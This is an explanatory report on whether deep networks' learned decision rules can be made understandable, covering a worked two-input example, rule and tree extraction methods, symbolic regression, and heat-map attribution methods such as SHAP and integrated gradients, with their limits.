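# Whether and how the learned decision rules of deep networks can be made understandable to people

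## What is a learned decision rule, and what counts as understanding it?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a diagnosis, by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. A deep network has several layers between input and output. Its makers supply examples with the right answers attached, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network until its outputs mostly match those answers, so nobody writes down the conditions for giving each answer. The finished network's decision rule is its fixed mapping from inputs to outputs. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to make these rules understandable to people.

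In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. They used 128,175 images, each assessed three to seven times by human graders. They write that deep learning removes the need to specify rules explicitly, and no line of the program describes a damaged blood vessel. Grading a retina and choosing a chess move are both narrow tasks, with a fixed kind of input and a fixed set of answers.

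### Neurons, weights and training

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and puts the total, z, through a fixed function. One common choice is max(0, z), which replaces a negative total with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. The result, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to neurons in the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the brightness of individual pixels and the last produces the answer. The layers between are called hidden layers. Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* gives the usual picture, in which early layers pick out lines and edges and later ones respond to more abstract arrangements. People choose the number of layers, the number of neurons and the function each neuron applies, but not the weights.

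Training sets the network's weights, which usually start at random values. For each example, the training procedure compares the network's output with the right answer and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many times over the training examples. Afterwards, developers test the network on examples not used in training.

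In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Creel distinguishes the algorithm that guides learning from the algorithm that results from it. People wrote only the learning algorithm. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

### A network small enough to work by hand

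Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each a whole number from 0 to 4. It has two hidden neurons:

- h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

The network outputs yes when h1 + h2 exceeds 1 and no otherwise. It consists of six weights, each 1 or −1, and one threshold.

For the input (4, 1), h1 is 3 and h2 is 0, so the sum is 3 and the output is yes. For (2, 3), h1 is 0 and h2 is 1. The sum is 1, which does not exceed 1, and the output is no. Working through all 25 inputs gives this table:

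| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 | x2 = 2 | x2 = 3 | x2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| x1 = 1 | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| x1 = 2 | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| x1 = 3 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| x1 = 4 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |

The pattern can be described by a short rule, "the two numbers differ by at least 2", which holds for 12 of the 25 inputs. Since x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 have opposite signs, at most one hidden neuron is above zero at a time, so h1 + h2 is the gap between the two numbers. Because the numbers are whole, a gap of more than 1 is a gap of at least 2.

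That sentence appears nowhere in the weights. Deriving it took some algebra and the fact that the inputs are whole numbers. Like any short rule for a network, it applies only to some range of inputs. It is false if the inputs can be fractions. For example, for the inputs 0 and 1.2 the sum is 1.2 and the output is yes, although the numbers differ by much less than 2.

None of this carries over easily to a network that grades photographs. The table covered every possible input, but the number of possible grey images of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has more than 24,000 digits. The algebra was easy because the two hidden neurons can be on or off in only three combinations here, and within each combination the network reduces to one simple formula. With 300 such neurons there are about 2 × 10^90 conceivable combinations. Inputs produce only some of these, but still far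 too many to write out. A single pixel also doesn't mean anything to a person in the way that "the first number" does. According to Sullivan, a network with hundreds of layers has hundreds of millions of adjustable weights, and some researchers doubt that the rules of such networks have any short description.

A network can be hard to understand even when no information about it is missing. In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) observed that scientists know every connection in an artificial network, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning procedure and all of the network's training experience. Neuroscientists have nothing like this for a brain. Gao and Ganguli still considered it an open question what it would mean to understand the network.

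### Four things called understanding

Part of the difficulty is that people use "understanding" for at least four kinds of knowledge, and having one does not guarantee the others.

The most widely available kind of understanding is knowing how training produced the network. The makers of the retinal network know their images, their measure of error and their procedure for adjusting weights. But this understanding is incomplete. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that for a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. Nobody can promise in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes most work on the insides of networks as cataloguing their mechanisms, with much less explaining why training forms them. In any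 case, a person who learns only that a procedure adjusted six weights and a threshold until the errors disappeared has learned nothing about gaps between numbers.

Anyone with a copy of the network can predict its answers perfectly by running the copy, which seems too easy to count as understanding. The philosophers de Regt and Dieks argued in 2005 that an imaginary oracle that predicts every observation correctly would not be a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how its predictions come about. *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience* (Chirimuuta, 2018) applies their test to neural networks. Under this test, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. The two-input network passes, because a person who has the rule can see without computing anything that swapping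 the numbers never changes the output, and that adding 1 to both never does either.

Good predictions on tested inputs can also hide a difference that matters on other inputs. Raising the small network's threshold from 1 to 1.5 leaves all 25 outputs the same but changes the output for 0 and 1.2 from yes to no. Barez and colleagues describe the serious version of this problem, in which two models match on every test but one relies on features that still work in new conditions and the other relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a cue that happens to predict the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about.

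A third kind of knowledge is knowing which inputs matter. Attribution methods score each part of an input by its contribution to the output, and can display the scores for an image as a map of influential regions. The scores don't show what the network does with those inputs. In the small network, both numbers matter equally, but this is also true of a network with a different rule, which outputs yes when the two numbers add up to 5 or more.

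The most demanding kind of understanding is knowing the steps the network computes. Barez and colleagues use the term mechanistic interpretability only for work that examines a network's internal parts and also intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. One basic intervention is ablation, or switching off a part to see what changes. If h1 in the small network is fixed at zero, the output is yes only when x2 exceeds x1 by at least 2. Six of the twelve yes answers disappear, all of them where x1 is larger. This shows what h1 contributes. The table of outputs could not have shown it, because a program that stores a list of the twelve yes pairs would produce the same table without any subtraction.

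Working out the steps a network follows takes computing power and a great deal of researchers' time, and Barez and colleagues concede that the resulting accounts are often incomplete. They argue that knowing the steps is necessary when someone wants assurance about untested inputs or wants to show that a network lacks some ability, because testing outputs can only show that an ability is present.

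### How to describe an explanation

One of the properties researchers use to compare explanations is fidelity, the share of inputs on which an explanation gives the same answer as the network. Suppose someone explains the small network with the rule "x1 exceeds x2 by at least 2". This rule matches all 13 of the network's no answers and six of its 12 yes answers, so its fidelity is 19 out of 25, or 76 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule "always no" scores 52 per cent. Fidelity measures agreement with the network, including its mistakes, whereas accuracy measures agreement with the truth. Fidelity can also be measured for a surrogate, a simpler model trained to copy a network's outputs.

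In this report, simulatability is how well someone who has the explanation can predict what the network will do. Lipton's original definition is stricter and applies to the model itself. It requires that a person be able to take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the output. At one multiplication a second, a person would need more than three years to process a single input through a network that uses each of a hundred million weights once. There is no standard way to measure simulatability. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) counted people's correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, while earlier work recorded how far people's numerical estimates fell from the true output.

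Whether a person can simulate a model depends more on the model's size than on its type. Lipton and *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) both reject the view that decision trees are simulatable and neural networks are not. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions. A tree 20 questions deep can have more than a million end points, although any one case passes through only 20 questions. The two-input network is a neural network, yet a child could simulate it. The experiments in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) capped the depth of standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

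The tree also shows the difference between local and global explanation. A local explanation covers one input or its close neighbours, and a global explanation covers the whole rule. Near the input (4, 1), a higher x1 favours yes in the small network. Near (1, 4), a higher x1 favours no, since raising it from 1 to 3 turns a yes into a no. Both statements are correct locally, but neither holds for the whole rule. Creel makes a related objection to Lipton's definition, arguing that following the calculation from one input to one output is no evidence that a person understands the whole model, because that path may happen to be an easy one.

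A post-hoc explanation is made for a network after training. An inherently interpretable model is built so that people can follow its workings directly, usually by keeping it small or by making each part correspond to something a person can name. Post-hoc methods have the large practical advantage of leaving the network and its accuracy unchanged, but the explanation may come from a different process than the decision did. Lipton cites a system in which one model chose actions and a second model produced verbal reasons for them. The second model was trained to produce reasons resembling those human players had given, so its reasons could be plausible without describing how the first model chose. Lipton adds that human explanations may have the same problem, since people may decide by one process and explain by another.

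Readable parts don't guarantee understanding either. In a linear model, the weight on an input depends on which other inputs the model includes, so it can mislead someone who reads it as how strongly that input goes with the outcome. Lipton notes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

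### Opacity, and understanding the world through a model

Philosophers first took up these questions for computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on knowing or justifying the result. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to that person if their nature makes such knowledge impossible. Opacity is therefore relative to a person, and it also depends on which elements count as relevant. A large network is opaque to every human being if every multiplication is relevant, but it may not be if a correct summary of the rule is enough.

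Creel argues that checking every step of a long program could take more than a lifetime, and that a person who managed it might still not see how the steps combine. This is a reply to Humphreys, who had suggested that slowing a computation down until a person could inspect each step would in principle make it transparent. Creel therefore separates three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular data and hardware. For the small network, knowing the rule "differ by at least 2" gives functional transparency, and knowing what h1 and h2 each compute gives structural transparency. With a trained image classifier, an engineer can trace thousands of activations for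 one picture, arrive at the right output, and still be unable to say how the learned algorithm produces the classification, so Creel concludes that functional transparency is missing.

Sullivan asks instead whether scientists must understand a model to use it to understand the world. One of Sullivan's cases is Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of over 700,000 people to predict future illness. Its co-developer Joel Dudley said of such systems, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan thinks this matters less than it appears to, because understanding of disease is limited mainly by "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting what the model picks up to what happens in patients.

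The argument relies on a model whose procedure everyone could follow. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin with fewer than 30 per cent of its own kind among its neighbours. The board ended up segregated, but the model explained nothing about real cities until researchers gathered evidence on whether people's preferences actually drive where they move. Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, reports that others commonly echo Sullivan's view, though philosophers still disagree about how much machine-learning models can explain. With a complete account of the retinal network's rule, a doctor would know which patterns in a photograph lead to which grade, but it would take medical research to find out how those patterns relate to the disease.

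## Can a network be rewritten as rules, a decision tree or a formula?

The oldest way to make a network's decision rule readable is to build a surrogate from if–then rules. A typical surrogate is a list of rules such as "if blood pressure is above 140 and age is above 60, then high risk". A decision tree is another way of writing such a list, because each path from the first question to an end point is one rule. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and traced the first method to 1988. Many more followed in the 1990s, then interest declined before reviving in recent years. Most of the methods suit only networks with few hidden layers.

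Pedagogical methods feed the network inputs, record its outputs and learn rules from these pairs alone, so they work on any model. Decompositional methods also use the activations of the hidden neurons, usually one layer at a time.

### Learning a tree from a network's answers

The best-known early query-only method is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1995) introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It addresses a weakness of ordinary tree-learning programs. Every question in a tree divides the examples among its branches, so the questions near the bottom rest on very few of them. A trained network can label as many new examples as anyone cares to make. TREPAN uses this to grow a tree as follows:

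1. It runs the training examples through the network and replaces the true answers with the network's answers.
2. It starts with a single end point that holds all the examples. Where an end point holds too few, it generates new inputs that meet every condition on the path to that point and labels them with the network.
3. It chooses the question that best separates the network's different answers.
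4. It then moves to the end point with the most to gain, judged by the share of inputs that reach it multiplied by the share of those that the tree gets wrong.
5. It stops when the end points are nearly uniform or the tree reaches a size limit that the user has set.

TREPAN's questions can take the form "do at least M of these N conditions hold?", which saves a lot of space. For example, the single question "are at least three of these five symptoms present?" replaces ten ordinary rules, one for each possible set of three symptoms.

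Craven and Shavlik reported comprehensible trees with high fidelity to their networks. In a later application, *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, a TREPAN tree equalled the accuracy of a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Equal accuracy is weaker evidence than high fidelity that a tree reproduces its network's decisions, because two models that each predict a currency's direction correctly on 60 per cent of days could disagree on up to 80 per cent of days.

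### Rule size depends on vocabulary

The two-input network from the previous section outputs yes when two whole numbers from 0 to 4 differ by at least 2. In most extracted rule lists, a rule can only compare one input at a time with a fixed value. Under that restriction, a good short description of the network is "one number is at most 1 and the other at least 3". It agrees with the network on 21 of the 25 inputs, a fidelity of 84 per cent. It misses the yes answers for (0, 2), (2, 0), (2, 4) and (4, 2).

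This description consists of two rules, one for each order of the numbers, with "no" as the default answer. No other pair of such rules has higher fidelity. Adding a third raises the best possible fidelity to 88 per cent, a fourth to 92, a fifth to 96 and a sixth to 100. A perfect match requires six rules because each rule covers a rectangle in the table of outputs, while the border between yes and no runs diagonally. A rectangle that contains both (0, 2) and (1, 3), for example, must also contain (1, 2), where the answer is no. The smallest decision tree that matches all 25 outputs has 11 end points.

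If the inputs ran from 0 to 100 instead, an exact list would need 198 rules. If the rules can use the word "difference", one line is enough for either range. The number of rules therefore depends on how well the available terms suit the network, so a long list doesn't show that the network is doing something complicated.

El Mekkaoui and colleagues describe "oblique" rules, whose conditions can include weighted sums of inputs. These would solve the problem here, since x1 − x2 is a weighted sum, but they help less when the sum combines thirty medical measurements. In *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies, Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) note that the readability of a rule list depends on its length, its notation and whether its terms mean something to the reader. They found few studies that tested explanations on people, so researchers usually count rules instead of measuring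 readability.

### Working back through the hidden layers

The small network also shows how a decompositional method works. Since at most one of its hidden neurons is above zero at a time, two short rules describe its output: yes if h1 exceeds 1, and yes if h2 exceeds 1. The method then restates each condition in terms of the inputs. "h1 exceeds 1" becomes three rules: x1 at least 2 and x2 equal to 0, x1 at least 3 and x2 at most 1, or x1 equal to 4 and x2 at most 2. The condition on h2 becomes three more, which gives the same six rules as before. The increase from two rules to six comes entirely from translating conditions on hidden neurons into conditions on single inputs.

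*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended this kind of procedure to networks with several hidden layers. It fits decision trees that predict the output from the last hidden layer, then restates every condition in terms of the layer before, and continues until the conditions refer only to inputs. This can multiply the number of rules at each layer. If a rule has three conditions and each one turns into four alternative rules, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations to write down.

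*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, a method that avoids this multiplication. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE learns rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. For each rule, it then marks which training examples satisfy the whole "if" part and fits a tree that predicts those marks directly from the inputs. If that tree yields four rules, the list grows by four instead of 64. The rules from all layers then vote on the answer.

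They compared ECLAIRE with an updated version of DeepRED and with a query-only baseline, which relabelled the training examples with the network's answers and then fitted rules to them. The table gives fidelity and number of rules, both averaged over five divisions of the data.

| Task | Query-only | DeepRED | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic XOR task | 53.0%, 1 rule | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules |
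| Breast cancer, immune-staining subtype | 93.0%, 22 rules | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules |
| Breast cancer, tissue type | 89.3%, 13 rules | 89.3%, 599 rules | 89.4%, 30 rules |
| Particle detection (MAGIC) | 85.4%, 58 rules | 81.0%, 5,143 rules | 87.4%, 396 rules |
| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 94.1%, 151 rules | 86.4%, 263 rules | 94.6%, 1,485 rules |
| Letter recognition, 26 answers | 60.3%, 468 rules | 4.1%, 16,203 rules | 55.7%, 1,219 rules |

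The XOR task is the best case for looking inside the network. Each input is a list of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes if exactly one of the first two is above one half. Knowing only one of those two numbers leaves the odds of a yes at about fifty-fifty. A tree-learning program that picks one question at a time therefore can't find a useful first question, and the baseline gave the same answer for every input. The network's hidden layers had already combined the two numbers, and ECLAIRE could use that combination to build its rules. Those rules rarely mentioned the eight irrelevant inputs, but ECLAIRE needed 87 of them on average for a pattern that two rules and a default can express exactly.

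On the four real tasks with two possible answers, using the hidden layers raised fidelity by no more than two percentage points over the query-only baseline and took between two and ten times as many rules. With 26 possible answers, both methods did badly, although the network itself was 95 per cent accurate. ECLAIRE's rules for tissue type were 88.9 per cent accurate, but about 91 per cent of those cases belong to one class, so always naming that class would be right more often.

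ECLAIRE uses the hidden layers to find its rules, but the finished rules refer only to inputs. A reader therefore learns no more about the network's steps than from a tree built only by querying the network. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) instead keeps the hidden neurons as intermediate terms in its rules. It uses answer set programming, a logical language in which a conclusion can depend on the absence of evidence for something else.

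One example is a small network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The extracted program has six rules. The output is 0 if the activation of a certain neuron in the second hidden layer is at most −0.37, and 1 otherwise. That activation is low enough if the activation of a certain neuron in the first hidden layer is either at most 0.22, which happens when both inputs are 0, or above 0.75, which happens when both are 1. The rules mention only one of the four neurons in the first hidden layer and one of the two in the second. A tree-learning program chose those two because their activations separated the cases. This doesn't establish that the network relies on them and not on the others, so the rules may not describe the network's steps, even though they appear to.

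Trieu and Son tested the system on the ten-number XOR task and on a harder version that depends on three of the numbers. In the best configurations, the network was 96.3 per cent accurate and the extracted program 94 per cent on the first task, compared with 91.9 and 83.4 per cent on the second. They calculate what they call fidelity by comparing these accuracies, not individual answers. Since both tasks have only two possible answers, the accuracies imply that the network and program agreed on between 90 and 98 per cent of cases in the first task and between 75 and 92 per cent in the second. Trieu and Son give no rule counts, but note that the program grows in proportion to the network and may be hard to inspect by eye.

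### Short rules for medical tables

The shortest recent rule sets come from *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026), a query-only system that shares its name with a method from 1995. Its evolutionary search starts with 100 rule sets. In each of 200 generations, it scores every rule set by how often it gives the same answer as the network, then makes new ones by recombining and altering the best. In some runs, the search also favoured rule sets with fewer conditions.

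They applied it to networks trained on tables of breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes data. Without the pressure for brevity, the rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset and how much of it the network had been trained on. Adding that pressure reduced the averages to between 1.5 and 14. This lowered accuracy only slightly, and sometimes raised it. In one breast cancer experiment, accuracy rose from 93.8 per cent for rule sets averaging 73 conditions to 96.1 per cent for those averaging about two, compared with 97.9 per cent for the network itself.

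Kodavanti and colleagues also tested patients whose measurements were more extreme than any in the training data, and the rules were often more accurate than the network. In another of the breast cancer experiments, the network was right on 75.9 per cent of these patients and the short rules on 92.5 per cent. That accuracy is a good reason to use the rules, but they explain the network poorly here, because the two must have disagreed on at least 16.6 per cent of these patients. Short rules evolved directly from the data, without a network, did about as well.

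The query-only approach doesn't need the original data, which hospitals often can't share. Kodavanti and colleagues tried it by generating random inputs within the range of each measurement and labelling them with the network. Accuracy usually fell, for example from 93.8 to 88.3 per cent in one breast cancer comparison. They suggest that the random inputs included many combinations of measurements unlike any real patient's, and that the rules copied the network's unreliable answers for them. TREPAN reduces this problem by generating inputs that resemble the training data, but this requires some knowledge of that data.

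### Searching for a formula

When the inputs are quantities with a numerical relationship, a formula may be much shorter than any list of rules. Symbolic regression searches for such a formula automatically. The user supplies building blocks, such as the input variables, constants, addition, multiplication and square roots. A program assembles these into candidate formulas, keeps the ones that fit well for their length, alters and recombines them, and repeats. It usually returns the best formula it has found at each length, so a person can decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

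For the small network, the target could be the sum h1 + h2 over the 25 inputs. The best constant is 1.6, with an average squared error of 1.44, and no weighted sum of x1 and x2 improves on it. If the building blocks include absolute value, the search can find |x1 − x2|, which has no error. If they include only addition, subtraction and multiplication, it can find (x1 − x2)². Its value can differ from h1 + h2, but it exceeds 1 in exactly the same cases, so it reproduces every answer. Both formulas also work for fractions, unlike the rule "the numbers differ by at least 2".

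Most symbolic regression fits formulas directly to data. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues instead fitted them to the parts of a trained network in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). They used graph neural networks, in which one small network calculates how each object influences each of its neighbours and another combines those influences to predict what happens next. During training, they encouraged the first network to express each influence in as few numbers as possible. They could then search for a formula for that network alone, with only a few inputs, such as the masses of two particles and the distance between them.

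The search recovered known force laws from networks trained on simulated particles. In a simulation of dark matter, it found a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby structures. The extracted formulas outperformed the networks on data unlike the training data. As with the medical rules, this supports the formulas as science but suggests that they don't describe the networks on all inputs.

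Lemos and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering Orbital Mechanics with Machine Learning*, trained a graph network on 30 years of movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. They then applied symbolic regression to the force the network had learned and got a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. The method also estimated the bodies' masses, which the researchers had not supplied. But they had built a lot of physics into the network, including Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that the laws of physics are the same in every place and direction. Symbolic regression then only had to find one relationship among a few quantities that physicists had already named.

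### Why images are harder

Formulas and rules work best when there are few inputs and each has a meaning of its own. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, which form about 50 million pairs that a rule could compare. A pixel's meaning also changes from one picture to the next, unlike the meaning of "age above 60", which is the same for every patient. A pixel that shows a dog's ear in one photograph can show grass if the dog moves slightly to the left.

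In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025) tried to express rules in better terms than single pixels. They trained one network to guess an image's class from the content and position of a small square patch, usually seven pixels wide. A second network classified the image using both the pixels and these guesses, and they extracted rules from this second network. One rule for the digit 9 requires three patches around the loop to look like part of a 9 and a patch near the bottom not to look like part of an 8.

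The rules are short, with three or four conditions on average, but there are very many of them. The method keeps adding rules until they cover every training image, and each rule must agree with the network on all the training images it covers. When no rule covers a new image, the system uses the network's own answer, so Boutay and colleagues count that image as agreement. The last column leaves such images out.

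| Images | Rules | Training images per rule | Reported fidelity | New images no rule covers | Fidelity on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,825 | 473 | 99.1% | 2.1% | 99.0% |
| Faces, happy or not (FER2013) | 7,277 | 23 | 91.5% | 16.0% | 89.9% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 22,233 | 6 | 76.6% | 24.4% | 69.0% |

The digits and faces are mostly centred and similar in size. The animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 appear at any position, angle and scale, and the method needed almost one rule for every two of the 50,000 training images. A list that long is closer to a catalogue of examples than to a general description. The rules also rely on terms such as "this patch looks like part of a 9", which are outputs of another neural network whose decision rule remains unexplained.

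Another approach describes only part of the network's behaviour, but with a guarantee. In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) start from a single input and look for a condition under which the network always gives the same answer. They write the network as a set of logical constraints and use a solver to prove that this input cannot lead to any other answer. From the proof they derive a looser condition that still rules out every other answer. For the input (4, 1) in the small network, a condition that restricts x1 and x2 separately might be "x1 is at least 3 and x2 is at most 1". A condition that can combine them could be "x1 − x2 is greater than 1", which covers more inputs. Both conditions guarantee that the network answers yes, even when x1 and x2 are fractions.

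These conditions are never wrong where they apply. A fidelity score can't establish this, because it is measured only on a sample of inputs. However, the conditions are hard to prove for large networks. Kolárik and colleagues sped up the proofs by fixing selected hidden neurons in the on or off state they have for the starting input, which let them handle deeper networks than earlier logical methods could. They acknowledge that the resulting formulas are still large and complex, and people need further tools to turn them into pictures they can interpret.

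*Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, a system that builds rules from hidden neurons instead of pixels. For each class, NeuroLogic selects the neurons that contribute most and finds the threshold for each one that best separates that class from the others. Each condition in the rules states that a particular neuron is above its threshold. The system records every combination of true and false conditions that the class's training examples produce, and people then try to work out what each condition means.

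On a classic table of four measurements for each of 150 iris flowers, three short rules reproduced the network's pattern of right and wrong answers exactly. One of them, translated into measurements, classifies a flower with short enough petals as a setosa. On handwritten digits, NeuroLogic's rules were 89.4 per cent accurate on new images, against 97.6 for the network, and used an average of 1,637 combinations for each of the ten digits. When the researchers replaced the hidden neurons with templates that people could compare with the image, accuracy fell to 83.4 per cent. DeepRED repeatedly crashed on the same network.

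Geng and colleagues also applied NeuroLogic to ResNet-50, a large network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The rules were 71.3 per cent accurate, compared with 76.1 for the network, a small loss for a task on which earlier methods had produced no comparable rules. They don't report how often the rules and the network gave the same answer. With 15 conditions and an average of 236 combinations per class, the full set has about 236,000 combinations. The rules cover only the final step, from the last hidden layer to the answer, and don't explain how the network turns pixels into that layer's activations.

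To make the conditions readable, Geng and colleagues named each neuron by looking at the image regions that activated it. This gave rules such as "nose and ears and legs means English springer", which held for all 892 images of that breed that they checked. The count doesn't show how many other breeds also satisfy the rule, and many could, since most dogs have a nose, ears and legs. The names are also uncertain. They first describe one neuron as responding to the road and trees around garbage trucks, and later as responding to the body of the truck.

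## Do heat maps and concept tests show what a network responds to?

Rules and formulas work poorly for images because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. Attribution methods avoid this problem by scoring each pixel's contribution to the network's output, one image at a time. A heat map, or saliency map, shows these scores as colours. A doctor can use it to see whether the bright area covers a tumour or a label in the corner of the scan.

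### How attribution methods calculate scores

Gradient saliency uses the slope of the output with respect to each input:

score of input i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Here S is a number the network computes before it gives its answer, such as its score for "dog". The slope is how fast S changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay the same. In the two-input network from the earlier sections, which outputs yes when two whole numbers differ by at least 2, S can be h1 + h2, the gap between the numbers. At (4, 1) the slopes are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, because raising x1 widens the gap and raising x2 narrows it.

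Slopes describe only small changes. Where S has levelled off, the slope can be close to zero for an input that matters a lot. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline input b, such as a black image, and moving in a straight line to the actual input x. It averages the slopes along the way and multiplies by the distance travelled:

score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

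The scores add up to the difference between S at x and S at b, but they depend on the baseline. With the baseline (0, 0), the scores for (4, 1) are 4 and −1. With (2, 2), they are 2 and 1. Both pairs add up to 3, the gap between 4 and 1. But the score for x2 is negative with the first baseline and positive with the second, because raising x2 from 0 to 1 narrows the gap and lowering it from 2 to 1 widens it.

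LIME scores the parts of an input without using slopes. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs each one through the network and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. The fitted weights are the scores. With photographs, LIME usually makes the copies by hiding patches of the image, so it scores patches instead of pixels.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the n inputs. For any set A of inputs, let v(A) be the network's average output when the inputs in A keep their actual values and the others vary. Then:

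score of input i = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A ∪ {i}) − v(A)]

The sum runs over every set A that leaves out input i, and |A| is the number of inputs in A. The formula gives the average change in v when input i is revealed, across every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. The number of sets doubles with each extra input, so SHAP, the best-known tool for this, usually estimates the scores.

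The two-input network is small enough for an exact calculation. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, and averaging over all the possible values of whatever is missing, gives these averages for (4, 1):

| Inputs revealed | Average output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.48 |
| x1 = 4 | 0.6 |
| x2 = 1 | 0.4 |
| Both | 1 |

Revealing x1 first raises the average by 0.12, and revealing it second raises it by 0.6, so its score is the mean of the two, 0.36. For x2 the changes are −0.08 and 0.4, which gives 0.16. The scores add up to 0.52, the difference between the output, 1, and the original average, 0.48.

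These scores do not show that the network compares the two numbers. The rule "x1 is at least 2 and x2 is at least 1" does not compare them, yet it also gives yes for 12 of the 25 inputs, and its scores at (4, 1) are also 0.36 and 0.16. Starting from (4, 1), raising x2 to 3 changes only the network's answer, from yes to no, and lowering x2 to 0 changes only the other rule's answer.

### The same scores for different rules

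Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

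Suppose someone uses the scores to judge whether a network's output rises or falls as one input increases. The theorem shows that, in the worst case, the chance of recognising a rising output plus the chance of recognising a falling one cannot exceed 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The theorem applies to any flexible class of models, including neural networks of reasonable size, and to any two kinds of behaviour near the input.

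The proof is easiest to see with a single input, where completeness forces the score to equal the output at x minus the average output over the baseline. A flexible model can behave in any way far from x, so its behaviour near x doesn't determine that average. A model that rises near x can therefore have the same score as one that falls there. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

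Training may never produce such pairs of models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images, to check. They altered one input at a time to see whether raising it increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the results little better than chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but every method was close to chance on images. However, the image experiments scored individual pixels, while people usually read a heat map by its larger regions.

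They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing the network directly. For a ten-pixel watermark, about 20,000 runs would show with over 90 per cent probability, and with no false alarms, whether small changes to it noticeably affect the output. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even simpler case against SHAP. Its model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. When x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is. When x1 is 0, the output is −0.5 if x2 is 0 and 1.5 if x2 is 1. At (1, 1), changing x2 alone doesn't change the output, yet the Shapley scores are 0 for x1 and 0.25 for x2. The score for x1 is 0 because revealing x1 first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, revealing it after x2 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1, and these two effects cancel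 out.

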